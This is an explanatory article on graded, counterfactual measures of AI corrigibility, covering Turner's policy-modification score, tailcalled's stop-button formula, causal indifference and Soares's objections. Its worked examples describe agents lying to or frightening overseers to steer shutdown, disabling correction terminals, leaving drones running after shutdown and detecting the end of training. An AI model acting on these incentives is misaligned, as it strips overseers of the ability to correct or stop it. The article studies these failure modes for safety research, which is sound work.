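# Scoring corrigibility by how an AI agent responds to counterfactual overseers

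## What a graded measure of corrigibility tries to capture

In AI safety research, an AI agent is corrigible if its overseers can correct it and it does not manipulate them. An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a program that carries out tasks on a computer. Its overseers are the people entitled to correct it, such as its developers or the company that operates it. Correction ranges from switching the agent off to giving it a new goal. Early definitions describe corrigibility in words, without a scale. Several researchers have since tried to quantify it by working out how the agent's behaviour, or the outcome, would change if the overseers had wanted, said or done something else.

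### The 2015 criteria

Later work mostly starts from the definition that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave in *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper written largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these four:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its overseers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
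2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to tell the overseers about the fault.
4. It preserves the overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

The requirements of corrigibility are hard to meet because an agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist correction. The standard way to describe a goal is with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises a utility function U will usually get more U if it keeps maximising U. It therefore has an incentive to stop anyone from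 replacing U, even if it knows that its overseers intended a different function.

A shutdown button illustrates the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 10 units of utility if it carries on working and 4 if it is shut down, and that the overseer has an even chance of pressing the button. If the agent is honest, it expects 7 units. If a reassuring lie would reduce the value of its work to 9 but cut the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 from lying, so it lies. If shutdown is worth 20 instead of 4, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. Honest work brings an expected 15, while an alarming stunt that reduces the value of its work to 9 and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten brings 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved the general result for manipulation of this kind. Below some value of shutdown,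 the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press, and above some value it will give up some to cause one.

In both versions the agent shuts down whenever someone presses the button, but it still largely controls whether anyone does.

### Why a yes-or-no label is too coarse

The four criteria already contain degrees. Assisting a correction is better than tolerating it, and repairing a broken button is better than reporting it. But using the criteria as a pass/fail test gives very little information, because nearly everything fails. Carey and Everitt reviewed the field in *Human Control* (2023) and found no algorithm that satisfied all four.

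The failures were not equally bad, though. One family of methods, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward if a shutdown instruction arrives, so that it gains nothing by influencing the instruction. (In the example above, this makes shutdown worth 10.) Such an agent still has no reason to look after equipment that only matters during a shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that will not stop. A refinement, causal indifference, gives the agent both reasons but no incentive to keep the human properly informed. This is plainly an improvement, but a yes-or-no label would count both methods as failures.

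A pass-or-fail label such as "accepts correction" also cannot distinguish between two agents that both accept correction. Correcting an agent often means giving it a new policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. If overseers can move one agent to only one new policy but can move another to either of two, the second is more corrigible, because the overseers have more say over what it becomes.

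### Why a record of obedience is not enough

An agent may carry out an order because the order happens to suit it, so the share of logged orders it carried out is not a reliable measure of its corrigibility.

Suppose an agent manages a company's old files. Whenever the disk is nearly full, the overseer tells the agent to delete them, and the rest of the time the overseer tells it to keep them. The agent ignores these messages and follows its own rule of deleting old files whenever the disk is nearly full, so its actions have always matched the orders. But if the overseer had asked it to delete the files while the disk was half empty, the agent would have kept them, and if the overseer had asked it to keep them when the disk was nearly full, it would have deleted them anyway.

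Recent work on language models also distinguishes obedience from agreement. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) calls a model compliant if it follows a user's instruction even when its own explanation favors another option. If the model would have made the same choice without the instruction, its compliance reveals little about whether users can steer it.

The missing information is about situations that did not arise, which researchers usually represent with a causal diagram. Each variable is a point in the diagram, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. For the file agent, arrows run from the state of the disk to the overseer's wish, from that wish to the order, and from the state of the disk to the agent's action. There should also be an arrow from the order to the agent's action, but it is absent.

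A counterfactual intervention, written do(X = x) in the notation of Carey and Everitt, replaces whatever normally determines the variable X with a chosen constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from selecting the occasions when X happened to equal x. On the days when the overseer ordered a deletion, the disk was nearly full, and the full disk explains what the agent did. Under do(order = delete), the disk stays as it is, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the order.

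Carey and Everitt use this distinction to separate two grades of obedience. Let H = 0 stand for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the agent having shut down. An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

which means that it would certainly shut down if someone made the request. It is obedient only "on distribution" if the combination of a request and a failure to shut down never actually occurs. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If the chatbot were charming enough that nobody ever asked it to stop, it would be obedient on distribution by default, even if it would have answered a request by opening a new chat window.

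Soares and colleagues describe an agent that behaves as its overseers intend only until it is powerful enough to escape correction, and then pursues its own goal. Such an agent might pass every test of how it would respond if today's order were different. To detect it, a measure must also cover later situations in which the agent has more power.

### A template in three steps

The graded measures have a common shape.

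1. Choose something about the overseer to vary, such as an order or a wish.
2. Hold the agent's policy fixed.
3. Measure how much the response changes.

An agent's action can vary while its policy stays fixed, because a policy is a rule that can give different actions for different orders. If overseers can rewrite the policy itself, the calculation holds the agent's starting policy fixed. For the file agent, the calculation compares what the agent does when the order is "delete" and when it is "keep", with the disk in the same state both times. The agent does the same thing under both orders, so the overseer's influence through orders is zero.

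*Stop button* (2021), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, describes how an AI might carry out the procedure using its own model of the world. The model runs forward as usual, except that the program keeps resetting one variable, "human wants to press the button", to the chosen value. This requires a model modular enough that the program can locate such a variable, and tailcalled was unsure how anyone would build one.

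One way to measure the change in the third step is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable tells you about another. For an input X and a response Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Take a switch with two positions, run and stop, which the overseer chooses equally often. If the switch always works, the pairs (run, runs) and (stop, stops) each have probability ½. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. If the switch is dead and the agent runs regardless, the position of the switch tells you nothing about the agent. Every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the switch carries 0 bits. In between, a switch that does the opposite of its label one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

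Mutual information depends on how often the overseer uses each input, which is a problem for a stop button that people hope never to press. If the overseer chooses "stop" one time in a hundred, even a perfect switch carries only about 0.08 bits. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing how often to use each input. For the perfect switch it is 1 bit, however rarely anyone wants to stop the agent. Capacity can be higher when there are more outcomes. Heitzig and Potham note in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) that k outcomes allow at most log₂ k bits. An overseer who can leave an agent alone or move it to one new policy has two options, and so 1 bit of control. Adding a second new policy gives three options, or about 1.58 bits.

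These quantities measure how much an agent's behavior depends on its overseers, not whether it obeys them or does any good. A switch with its labels reversed still carries a full bit, even though it does the opposite of what its labels say. An agent that responds faithfully to its overseers can also do harm if they steer it badly. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent in a one-round game with an off switch. Some policies are corrigible but harmful on average, and others are beneficial but not corrigible. Showing that an agent with a high responsiveness score is beneficial would therefore require a separate argument about how its overseers are likely to use their influence.

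### What the template leaves open

Scoring an agent with these three steps requires further choices, the most important of which is what to vary. Changing the overseer's order but not the wish behind it tests whether the agent responds to what the overseer says. Changing the wish, and letting the order change as a result, tests the whole path from what the overseer wants to what happens. In the follow-up post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled takes the second approach, using the example of an AI that plans the food for a meetup. In each training episode, people talk as though they want a randomly chosen dish, and the AI's reward depends on whether they get it.

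Whoever designs the measure must also choose how much weight to give each alternative overseer. The same post acknowledges that the formula in *Stop button* left these weights undefined. A person who wants to stop an AI might try at once or wait an hour, for example, and the formula needs a chosen distribution over such possibilities. The weights greatly affect the score if an agent responds well to common requests and badly to rare ones.

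A designer must also choose whether to measure the response in the agent's next action, its later policy, the state of the world, or how good that state is by the overseer's standards. An order can affect some of these without affecting others. For example, an agent might halt on command after building a second agent that continues the work, so the order changes the first agent's action but not the outcome.

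Some measures also need a baseline. One could compare the overseer's position with what it would have been if nobody had turned the agent on, or if the agent had followed the null policy of doing nothing. One could also compare the overseer's actual order with one that somebody with quite different wishes would have given. The result also depends on the period measured. If a shutdown takes an hour, the overseer appears to have full control when measured over a day but none when measured over the first minute.

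Researchers have made these choices in several ways. Policy-modification corrigibility measures how many different policies an overseer could install in an agent. The stop-button approach rewards an agent for a causal link between what people want and what happens. Another proposal measures how much better the world is, by the overseer's values, when the overseer acts on those values rather than on randomly drawn ones. Other measures, such as a recent one by Heitzig and Potham, assess how well people could achieve each of many possible goals, given how the AI behaves. Carey and Everitt use exact conditions for safe shutdown instead of a scale, and an agent either meets them or fails.

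## Turner: how many policies an overseer can install

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, worked out the formula for policy-modification corrigibility in the summer of 2020 and published it in a forum post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). In an earlier post, Turner had considered only whether or not an agent let its overseer correct it. The formula instead gives a score that depends on how many policies the overseer could install.

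### A game in which actions can rewrite policies

Turner models the overseer and the AI as two players in a game with four ingredients:

- a set of states, S, that the world can be in
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function, T, which takes the current state and both players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state
- a policy-modification function, f, which takes a player's current policy, the state and both players' actions and gives the policy that this player will follow next.

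A policy here is a table with one action for every state. With four actions and three states there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible policies.

On each turn, both players take the action that their current policy prescribes. T then draws the next state, and f updates both policies. For example, when an overseer types new instructions into a terminal, f gives the AI a new policy. The AI's actions can likewise change the overseer's policy through f.

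T and f are part of the environment, so neither player controls them. In a game with a correction terminal, the AI may be able to unplug the terminal, but it cannot decide that typing into a working terminal has no effect. Turner also assigns no goals to the players. The game only describes what happens if they follow given policies.

The score also requires the set of policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the overseer. This set is meant to leave out strategies that no person could think of or carry out, such as typing a million-line program from memory.

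### The score and some small cases

For an AI policy that starts from state s at time t, the score at a later time n is

max over p of I(π_H(t); π_AI(n) | s, π_AI(t)).

Here π_H(t) is the overseer's policy at time t, π_AI(n) is the AI's policy at time n, and p is a probability distribution over the overseer's accessible policies. To compute the score, one draws an overseer policy from p, plays the game forward from s with the given AI policy, and notes the AI's policy at time n. The score is the maximum mutual information between the two policies over all choices of p, which makes it a channel capacity.

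Turner adapted the idea from empowerment, the information-theoretic channel capacity from an actor's actions to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (Salge et al., 2013) notes that it measures only potential influence, and that the action distribution that achieves this capacity is not the one the actor follows. Turner's score also measures potential influence, so an overseer who never uses the controls does not lower it.

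If nothing in the game is random, each overseer policy leads to exactly one final AI policy. The mutual information then equals the uncertainty about that final policy, which is greatest when all the reachable policies are equally likely. With N reachable policies, the score is log₂ N bits. For example, if an overseer can reliably install any of eight policies, the score is 3 bits. If the AI always ends up with the same policy, the score is log₂ 1 = 0, even if that policy is much better than the old one. Two ways of installing the same policy count once. Noiseless empowerment reduces to the same kind of logarithm, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is a standard numerical method for noisy cases.

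The score is highest when the overseer can install every possible policy, which gives 6 bits in the game with 64 policies. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls this perfect corrigibility but describes it as unrealistic. No overseer could install the best policy for every conceivable goal, and the agent may try to avoid correction or move out of the overseer's reach.

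Because the formula compares policies, an AI gets no credit for just reacting to the overseer. In Turner's example, an AI jumps left whenever the overseer does. Its actions depend entirely on the overseer's, but its policy never changes, so it scores nothing for this. By the same reasoning, an agent whose fixed policy is to halt whenever a switch points to "stop" scores nothing for halting, unless the modeler describes halting as a change of policy.

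### Colouring the walls

In Turner's main example, an overseer and an AI decide whether a room's walls should be red or blue. The walls start blue. On the first turn only the AI's action matters, and after that the result depends on both players. The overseer can "attempt" a colour, "determine" a colour (which is harder to override), or type a new policy for the AI into a correction terminal.

Turner does not calculate scores for this game, but a simplified version is easy to work out. Suppose that the overseer has four accessible policies, each of which consists of typing a different new policy into the terminal. If the AI does nothing, whatever the overseer types takes effect, and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The AI's other moves compare as follows:

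- It can disable the terminal. The change takes effect on the next turn, so an AI that does this on the first turn shuts the overseer out completely and scores 0. If it waits until the overseer is typing, that one correction still goes through.
- It can force a colour. The walls take that colour whatever the overseer does, and any correction typed during the turn has no effect. An AI that forces a colour on every turn scores 0.
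- It can manipulate the overseer at a strength of x%. With that probability, the walls take the AI's colour whatever the overseer does, and the overseer's correction is lost. If the overseer has only one chance to type, the score is 1 bit at 50% and 0.2 bits at 90%.
- It can persuade the overseer. Persuasion defeats an overseer who merely attempts the other colour, but not one who determines it. The terminal keeps working, so the score stays at 2 bits.

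The figures for manipulation depend on how long the overseer has. If each attempt at a correction has a 50% chance of failing and the overseer has three chances to type instead of one, all three attempts fail only one time in eight, and the score rises to 1.75 bits.

Persuasion leaves the score unchanged because the score is a maximum over everything the overseer could do, including ignoring the AI's arguments. Manipulation lowers the score because it works regardless of the overseer's policy. Turner writes this difference into the rules of the game. Outside the game, an AI might override people by feeding them biased information or playing on their emotions. Turner's test is whether the result still depends on what people want. After hearing honest and unfiltered arguments, people buy shoes in the color they like. If they buy red shoes whatever their goals, the influence was manipulation.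 Turner connects this to non-obstruction, the idea that an AI should not leave people less able to achieve their goals.

The score does not check whether overseers want the policies they install. If an AI manipulates every overseer into typing the same policy, the score drops to 0. But if it manipulates four kinds of overseer into typing four different policies, none of which they want, the score is still 2 bits. Turner raises this possibility as an open question. In the discussion below the post, tailcalled objected that writing manipulation into the rules requires defining it. That is easy in a toy example, but in a real application the AI could use any method the definition missed.

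### What the score has in its favour

The formula contains no utility function for the overseer, so nobody has to work out what people value before using it, and mistakes about human values cannot distort it. It can still be distorted by a wrong model of what people are able to do.

The score also depends on whether the overseer has the practical means to correct the AI. It is 0 if the AI kills or disables the overseer before any correction happens, or if the overseer has no physical way to reach the AI, however docile it is. If the overseer can change only one bit of the AI's policy per turn, the score starts low and rises as more turns pass. A more capable overseer can install more policies, which can also raise the score. Because the score describes an AI together with its overseer and their equipment, the same AI could score well in one laboratory and badly in another.

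*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, gives a reason to want a high score. Suppose nobody knows at first which goal the AI should pursue, and the AI spends its first t steps only in places from which it can certainly return to its starting point in k steps. If the overseer can then install any policy, they can send the AI back to the start and have it follow the best policy for the right goal. The thesis proves that this limits the worst-case loss as a proportion of what the AI could have achieved. The guarantee weakens as the delay gets longer. It also requires the overseer to be able to install the particular policy needed, which a high score short of the maximum does not ensure.

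### High scores for the wrong reasons

An AI that installed the opposite of every policy the overseer asked for, such as going right when the overseer specified left, would still get the maximum score, like the switch with its labels reversed. An overseer who knew about the reversal could ask for the opposite of what they wanted, but the score is the same if they don't know. Turner acknowledges the problem and notes that whether such a reversal is possible depends on f, which the AI does not control.

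Turner also describes an AI that kills the overseer just before changing its policy as the overseer requested. The correction goes through, so the score is high. Something similar can happen in the wall-colouring game if the AI disables the terminal while the overseer is typing. The overseer gets one correction and may never get another, but the score at time n counts the first correction in full. The formula also ignores the effort or resources the overseer needs to make a correction.

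Trivial changes can add up to a high score because every entry in the policy table counts equally. Suppose an AI has four possible actions in each of 100 situations, only one of which will ever arise. If the overseer can set its action only in that situation, the score is 2 bits. If they can set its actions only in the other 99, the score is 198 bits, although nothing they do will ever affect its behaviour. Turner recognises that an AI might steer people towards corrections for situations that will never occur, but thinks the problem disappears if the overseer can type in any policy, because steering the overseer towards a few harmless policies would then lower the score. That argument works for an AI with the maximum score, but it does not help compare two AIs that both fall short of it, as in the example.

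Choosing which policies count as accessible creates another problem. tailcalled's comments on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describe a person locked in a box with a computer that gives complete control over the AI to anyone who enters the right password. Entering the password is easy and would give the person enormous influence, so the AI counts as highly corrigible, even though the person may have no idea what the password is. Turner presumably wants to exclude such strategies from the accessible set, but tailcalled doubts that anyone could say exactly which ones to exclude.

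Because the formula takes the maximum over all distributions, it may put all the weight on strategies that people could follow but never would. tailcalled imagines an AI that promises to do whatever people ask as long as they first enter its eternal torture chamber. This AI would get a high score, although in practice nobody would ever correct it. Another commenter suggested replacing the sharp line between accessible and inaccessible policies with a sliding scale, on which a policy counts for less the more effort or suffering it takes for the overseer to find it and carry it out. Policies that require the unknown password or the torture chamber would then count for very little.

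The same commenter pointed out that there are far more ways for an AI to be bad than to be good. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI whose overseer can install any good policy but no bad ones scores about 100 bits, while an AI whose overseer can install any bad policy but no good ones scores about 166 bits and so ranks as much more corrigible. The commenter suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want, but this would bring back the assumptions about human values that Turner's formula avoids.

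These problems get worse if an AI tries to maximise the score. tailcalled argued that such an AI would begin by accepting changes to irrelevant parts of its policy, because an important change might stop it from looking for more ways to raise its score. Turner answered that the post was not meant as a way to build a corrigible AI, and on 3 December 2021 added a note that it only proposes a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility. Turner had already described the score in the post as hard to measure and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

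That reply answers the objections about an AI searching for loopholes, since nobody proposes to reward it for finding them. But the reversed requests and the 10⁵⁰ bad policies would also mislead someone who only wanted to compare two existing AIs. The score is most useful at the low end of the scale, where 0 means the overseer has no control over which policy the AI will have at the time of measurement. A high score doesn't show which policies are available or whether the overseer can get the one they want.

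### Why so few utility functions favour correction

In the wall-colouring game, almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room makes it optimal for the AI to force one colour, which earns the lowest possible corrigibility score. Turner had already studied this conflict between correction and reward in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021). VNM refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

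The world in this post has three places, A, B and C. An agent starts at B and receives a single reward after ten steps. On its first move it can disable correction, which leaves it free to go anywhere. If it does anything else, its overseers give it a new policy that takes it to A. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to that policy if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

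Suppose first that the reward depends only on where the agent ends up. If the agent allows correction, it gets the reward for A. If it disables correction, it can choose the best of the three places, including A. Allowing correction is therefore never better, and it is equally good only if no other place has a higher reward than A. When the rewards are all different, A has the highest one in a third of the ways of assigning them to the three places. With n places the fraction is 1/n, so the agent is less likely to accept a given correction when there are more places.

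Overseers usually want to be able to choose among several corrections. For the agent to be weakly corrigible whether they send it to A, B or C, each outcome must be at least as good as the other two, so all three rewards must be equal. The agent then has no reason to prefer any outcome, so it can't be strictly corrigible for even one of the corrections.

The reward could also depend on whether the overseers had corrected the agent. Four endings are then possible: the agent is at A after a correction, or at A, B or C without one. If the four rewards are all different, the corrected ending is the best in one quarter of the possible assignments. This time the agent can be made strictly corrigible to all three corrections, for example by giving it 10 for any ending after a correction and at most 5 for any ending without one.

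But suppose the overseers would normally leave the agent alone, and it can manipulate them into correcting it. The same rewards now give it a reason to do so, much as the agent in the shutdown example has a reason to stage an alarming stunt to get its button pressed. A utility function over final states ranks those states in a fixed order, whatever the rest of the world is like. If a corrected state ranks above all the uncorrected ones, the agent will try to reach that state even when the overseers would not have chosen to correct the agent.

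Turner's proof applies only to this one small environment, as Turner confirmed when a reader proposed a title that covered a whole class of environments. It covers rewards for the final state, with or without the final action, but not rewards for everything that happens along the way. A reward of that broader kind could penalise disabling correction, which Turner considers "a hacky prohibition" and not a deep solution. Another reader proposed compensating the agent whenever a correction happens, as utility indifference does. Turner replied that manipulating the overseers would still be one of the agent's optimal policies, so the agent would not be strictly corrigible.

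The analysis also assumes that the correction is the same whatever the agent does beforehand. If the overseers' choice of correction depends on the state of the world, the agent has less reason to avoid correction, because one of the possible corrections may suit its original goal. It also has more reason to manipulate the overseers into choosing that correction.

In a May 2023 note, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because it treats reward as the agent's goal and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal. In real machine learning, reward is usually a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the resulting policy is not optimal.

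Agents that do maximise something can avoid the result if their reward depends on how the environment works. Turner's example is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, relative to what that ability would have been under the null policy. If doing nothing leads to a correction that sends the agent to A, avoiding the correction leaves it able to move around and so incurs a penalty. If the default correction sends it to C, the same formula penalises avoiding that one. Turner found that this can give an agent a reason to allow shutdown without a reason to shut itself down, but only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

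*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a more recent method, which turns almost any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. The method predicts how much reward each action would bring if the agent could prevent changes to its goal without penalty. The agent then pursues this predicted reward myopically, without planning for later steps. Since the prediction already assumes that the goal won't change, the agent gains nothing by preventing a change.

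## Tailcalled: a causal link from what people want to what happens

Turner's score counts the policies an overseer could install, whether or not the overseer wants any of them. *Stop button* starts from what people want. In it, tailcalled argues that people control an AI if their wishes cause what happens, so the AI should be rewarded for that causal connection. tailcalled intended the formula for training, but it can also score an AI whose policy is already fixed.

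### The formula

The AI has a task and a stop button. Let B be high if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute, and low otherwise. Let V be the utility function for the task. The AI's utility is

U = B_s + V_f.

The subscripts stand for two interventions on people's wishes. B_s is the value B would have if people wanted to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if nobody did. With W for the wish, the formula is

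U = E[B | do(W = stop)] + E[V | do(W = continue)].

Both terms count regardless of what people actually want. An AI that would have blocked an attempt to stop it still loses B_s, even if nobody ever tries.

The effect shows up in the earlier shutdown example, where the agent got 10 units for honest work and 9 if it first told a reassuring lie or staged an alarming stunt. Now suppose shutting down on request is worth k units.

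| What the agent does | People want to stop it | Nobody wants to stop it | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | k | 10 | k + 10 |
| Tells a reassuring lie | k | 9 | k + 9 |
| Stages an alarming stunt | k | 9 | k + 9 |
| Disables the button | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Presses the button itself | k | 0 | k |

Honest work is the best option for every k above zero, because the intervention fixes what people want. In the stop world, people try to press the button even if the agent lies to reassure them. In the continue world, they leave it alone even if the agent stages something alarming. Trying to influence them therefore uses up a unit of work and gains the agent nothing.

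This removes only the motive created by the button. Tailcalled acknowledged that an AI whose task depends on people's trust may still gain from hiding its faults.

Tailcalled suggested training such an AI with a world model that has one part for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies. The training program swaps in people who want to press the button and adjusts the policy to raise B, then swaps in people who don't and adjusts the policy to raise V. The AI can tell which kind of people it faces only by watching them, so it has to rely on their behaviour to know what to do. The substitute people have to act as real people would, or the AI may learn to respond only to strange ways of reaching for a button.

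### Side effects

Some of the resulting incentives are welcome. If people trust a friendly AI so much that they decide to destroy its button, B_s falls, so the AI has a reason to talk them out of it. It also has a reason to keep people alive so that they can press the button, though tailcalled noted that it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. And because a person might trip on the way to the button, the AI has a reason to monitor everyone for signs that they want to press it, and then press it for them.

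The formula leaves open whose wish counts. Taken literally, it defines the continue world as one in which no human wants to stop the AI, so the AI would need the consent of everyone on Earth. tailcalled described this as unrealistic and considered counting only the wishes of one named person, or of whoever is nearby, but did not settle on either.

The most serious gap is that B requires only this particular AI to shut down, not any helpers it has built. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people press the button and the AI stops, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. This outcome still scores high on both terms of the formula. tailcalled thought the incentive to build such helpers would be weak, because in the continue world only accidents and non-human causes can press the button. Closing the gap would require an impact measure (a penalty for large effects on the world), which the proposal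 doesn't include.

### Intervening on the instruction instead of the wish

An older method, causal indifference, intervenes on the button rather than on people's wishes. It grew out of an idea of Chris Olah's, described in the forum post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In that post, the AI treats the chance of a press as given, but that chance has to match what its own behaviour brings about. In one example, the AI gets 10 for making ten paperclips if nobody presses the button, and 10 for shutting down at once if somebody does. Making ten paperclips provokes a press and shutting down at once does not, so neither choice is stable. The only solution is to pick between them at random, with even odds.

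Jessica Taylor discussed a version with fixed weights in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). Imagine a hidden three-sided die. On one rare result a mechanism jams the button, on another equally rare result it presses the button, and otherwise nothing happens. The AI's utility counts only the two rare results. Apart from a constant factor, it maximises

q E[U_a | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) E[U_b | do(pressed)],

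where U_a is the utility of its task, U_b the utility of shutting down and q the fixed weight. In both cases pushing on the button or guarding it makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to do either.

Taylor described two problems, crediting the second to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. First, the AI acts as if the button had no connection with anyone's attempt to press it, so anyone who knows better can win bets against it. Second, the AI has a reason to suppress resistance. When the button jams, people who wanted to stop the AI may turn to bombs, and since the AI counts exactly those cases, it gains by manipulating people not to use them.

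Intervening on the wish solves the problem of the bombs, provided it removes the wish to stop the AI by any means, not just by pressing this button. It also gives the AI a reason to protect everything that leads from the wish to the shutdown, including the person. Under causal indifference, the calculation starts at the button and leaves out everything before it. *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later forum post, has the same limitation. Its AI contains two subagents, one that assumes the button is pressed and one that assumes it isn't, and each can veto any action. This AI has no particular reason to avoid killing its operators as a side effect.

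The bad bets remain under either method. tailcalled imagined someone offering the AI a $100,000 bet on whether some very unsafe act would get it shut down. The AI assumes that its acts don't affect people's wish to stop it, so it takes the bet and does the act.

Carey and Everitt proved that causal indifference produces shutdown instructability, their exact standard for safe shutdown, under two conditions. Suppose the AI pays a penalty k if it fails to shut down when told to. Then:

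1. For every large enough k, any policy that is optimal under causal indifference must keep the human vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. Shutting the agent down must also do no harm in expectation.
2. At least one policy must be certain to obey a request.

The proof sets the penalty for disobedience, k, high enough to outweigh any gain in task reward. If expected task reward lies between −η and η, a policy that disobeys with probability p scores at most η − kp, while an obedient policy scores at least −η. The obedient policy therefore scores higher whenever k is greater than 2η/p.

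So the argument establishes obedience but only assumes vigilance, which can fail. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and manipulation can stop someone who wants one from asking. Manipulation also raises the AI's task reward, so a causally indifferent AI manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it receives. This leaves the human with an expected utility of −¼, worse than a shutdown. tailcalled's formula would not prevent this either, because the AI's reason to manipulate has nothing to do with the button.

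### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 definition of corrigibility, questioned the proposal in the comments on *Stop button*. Suppose the AI starts to build something lethal because doing so would increase V. People are horrified and want to shut it down, so the AI locks the doors that lead to the button. Soares could not see how the formula prevents this. People's wish to shut the AI down has ordinary causes, and the AI seems to care only about wishes imposed by an intervention. If the AI disregards wishes it has provoked, it has no reason to provoke them, but it apparently has no reason to honour them either.

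tailcalled answered that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people already want to press the button, B_s is simply what happens when they try, and a locked door lowers it. In training, the intervention can also arrive partway through a simulated run, after the AI has built its fortress. The policy then learns to let people in, whether or not their wish has a visible cause. As a reading of the formula this is right, though the training has to include such runs.

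Soares also argued that the AI would want to find out which intervention was in force. It could frighten people and watch how they reacted. If they ran for the button, it would shut down, and if they stayed strangely calm, it would know that it could pursue V. tailcalled replied that frightening people reveals nothing if their wishes never depend on what the AI does. But the post had suggested letting simulated people behave normally for a while before the swap, and a scare during that time would work as a test. tailcalled attributed this to an error in the write-up and said that each such run should begin with people who don't want to stop the AI.

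Soares recast the corrected version as two coin tosses. The first sets what people want at the start. The second, at an unknown later date, sets what they want from then on and what the AI should do. Suppose the wait for the second toss has a half-life of one year. After a week, there is only about a 1% chance that it has happened, so the AI has little reason to heed people who want to stop it, and it resists. After twenty years, there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that it hasn't happened, so the AI treats people's wishes as reliable evidence of what it should do.

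tailcalled then redefined the stop world to include any history in which somebody wants to press the button at some point. Soares thought the AI could still gain by frightening people to bring out the wish sooner, and suggested another version. People's desire for a shutdown rises and falls along a path that chance determines and the AI cannot affect. The AI's utility is B if the desire ever crosses a threshold, and V if it never does. Soares could not break this one in thirty seconds and called it progress, because an AI that assumes it cannot affect people's desire to stop it has no reason to deceive them about its purposes. It was tailcalled who found a fault. If the desire keeps changing at random for ever, it will almost certainly cross the threshold some day, so the AI should press its own button immediately.

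The lasting objection is that people's wish to stop the AI is independent of its behaviour in every training run but not in deployment. Soares expected a capable AI to notice this difference, conclude that training was over, and find that neither half of its utility function applied. tailcalled replied that training never rewards the AI for frightening people, so it would not learn to do so. Soares answered that evolution never selected people for inventing condoms, yet they invented them using general abilities that evolution had favoured for other reasons. Similarly, an AI that is good at working out what is going on, because this helps it make paperclips, could work out its effect on people. tailcalled later suggested that if frightening people never affects the button in the training data, a neural network would learn this as an exception. Soares thought a capable AI would find such an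 exception suspicious and probably work out the cause.

tailcalled admitted to having underestimated this problem, but thought a stop button would mostly escape it. Once somebody tries to stop the AI, it shuts down, so it sees very little of how people react to it. That defence is no use for instructions that leave the AI running.

### Planning a meal

In a follow-up post in December 2021, tailcalled conceded that the method gets exponentially worse when people want continuous control or more than one bit of control. In the post's example, an AI plans the food for a meetup and earns its reward by serving a randomly chosen dish. During training, people ask for that dish at random moments. Their requests are the AI's only evidence of which dish was chosen, so it listens to them.

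Suppose the AI suggests chili con carne at a real meetup, and somebody explains what is wrong with eating meat. It then suggests pizza, and somebody objects to the cheese. One objection straight after a suggestion might be a coincidence, but after several, the better explanation is that the suggestions prompt the objections. If so, the objections don't come from a dish that was fixed in advance, so they carry no information about the reward. The AI then has no reason to act on them and ignores feedback that a planner needs.

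Training does little to prevent this. Suppose, as an invented example, that one complaint in ten in training happens to come straight after a suggestion. Six in a row would then do so by chance once in a million times. An AI that stops listening after six such complaints loses almost no reward in training, but six in a row would be unremarkable at a real meetup. Each further exchange makes the real situation ten times rarer in the training data.

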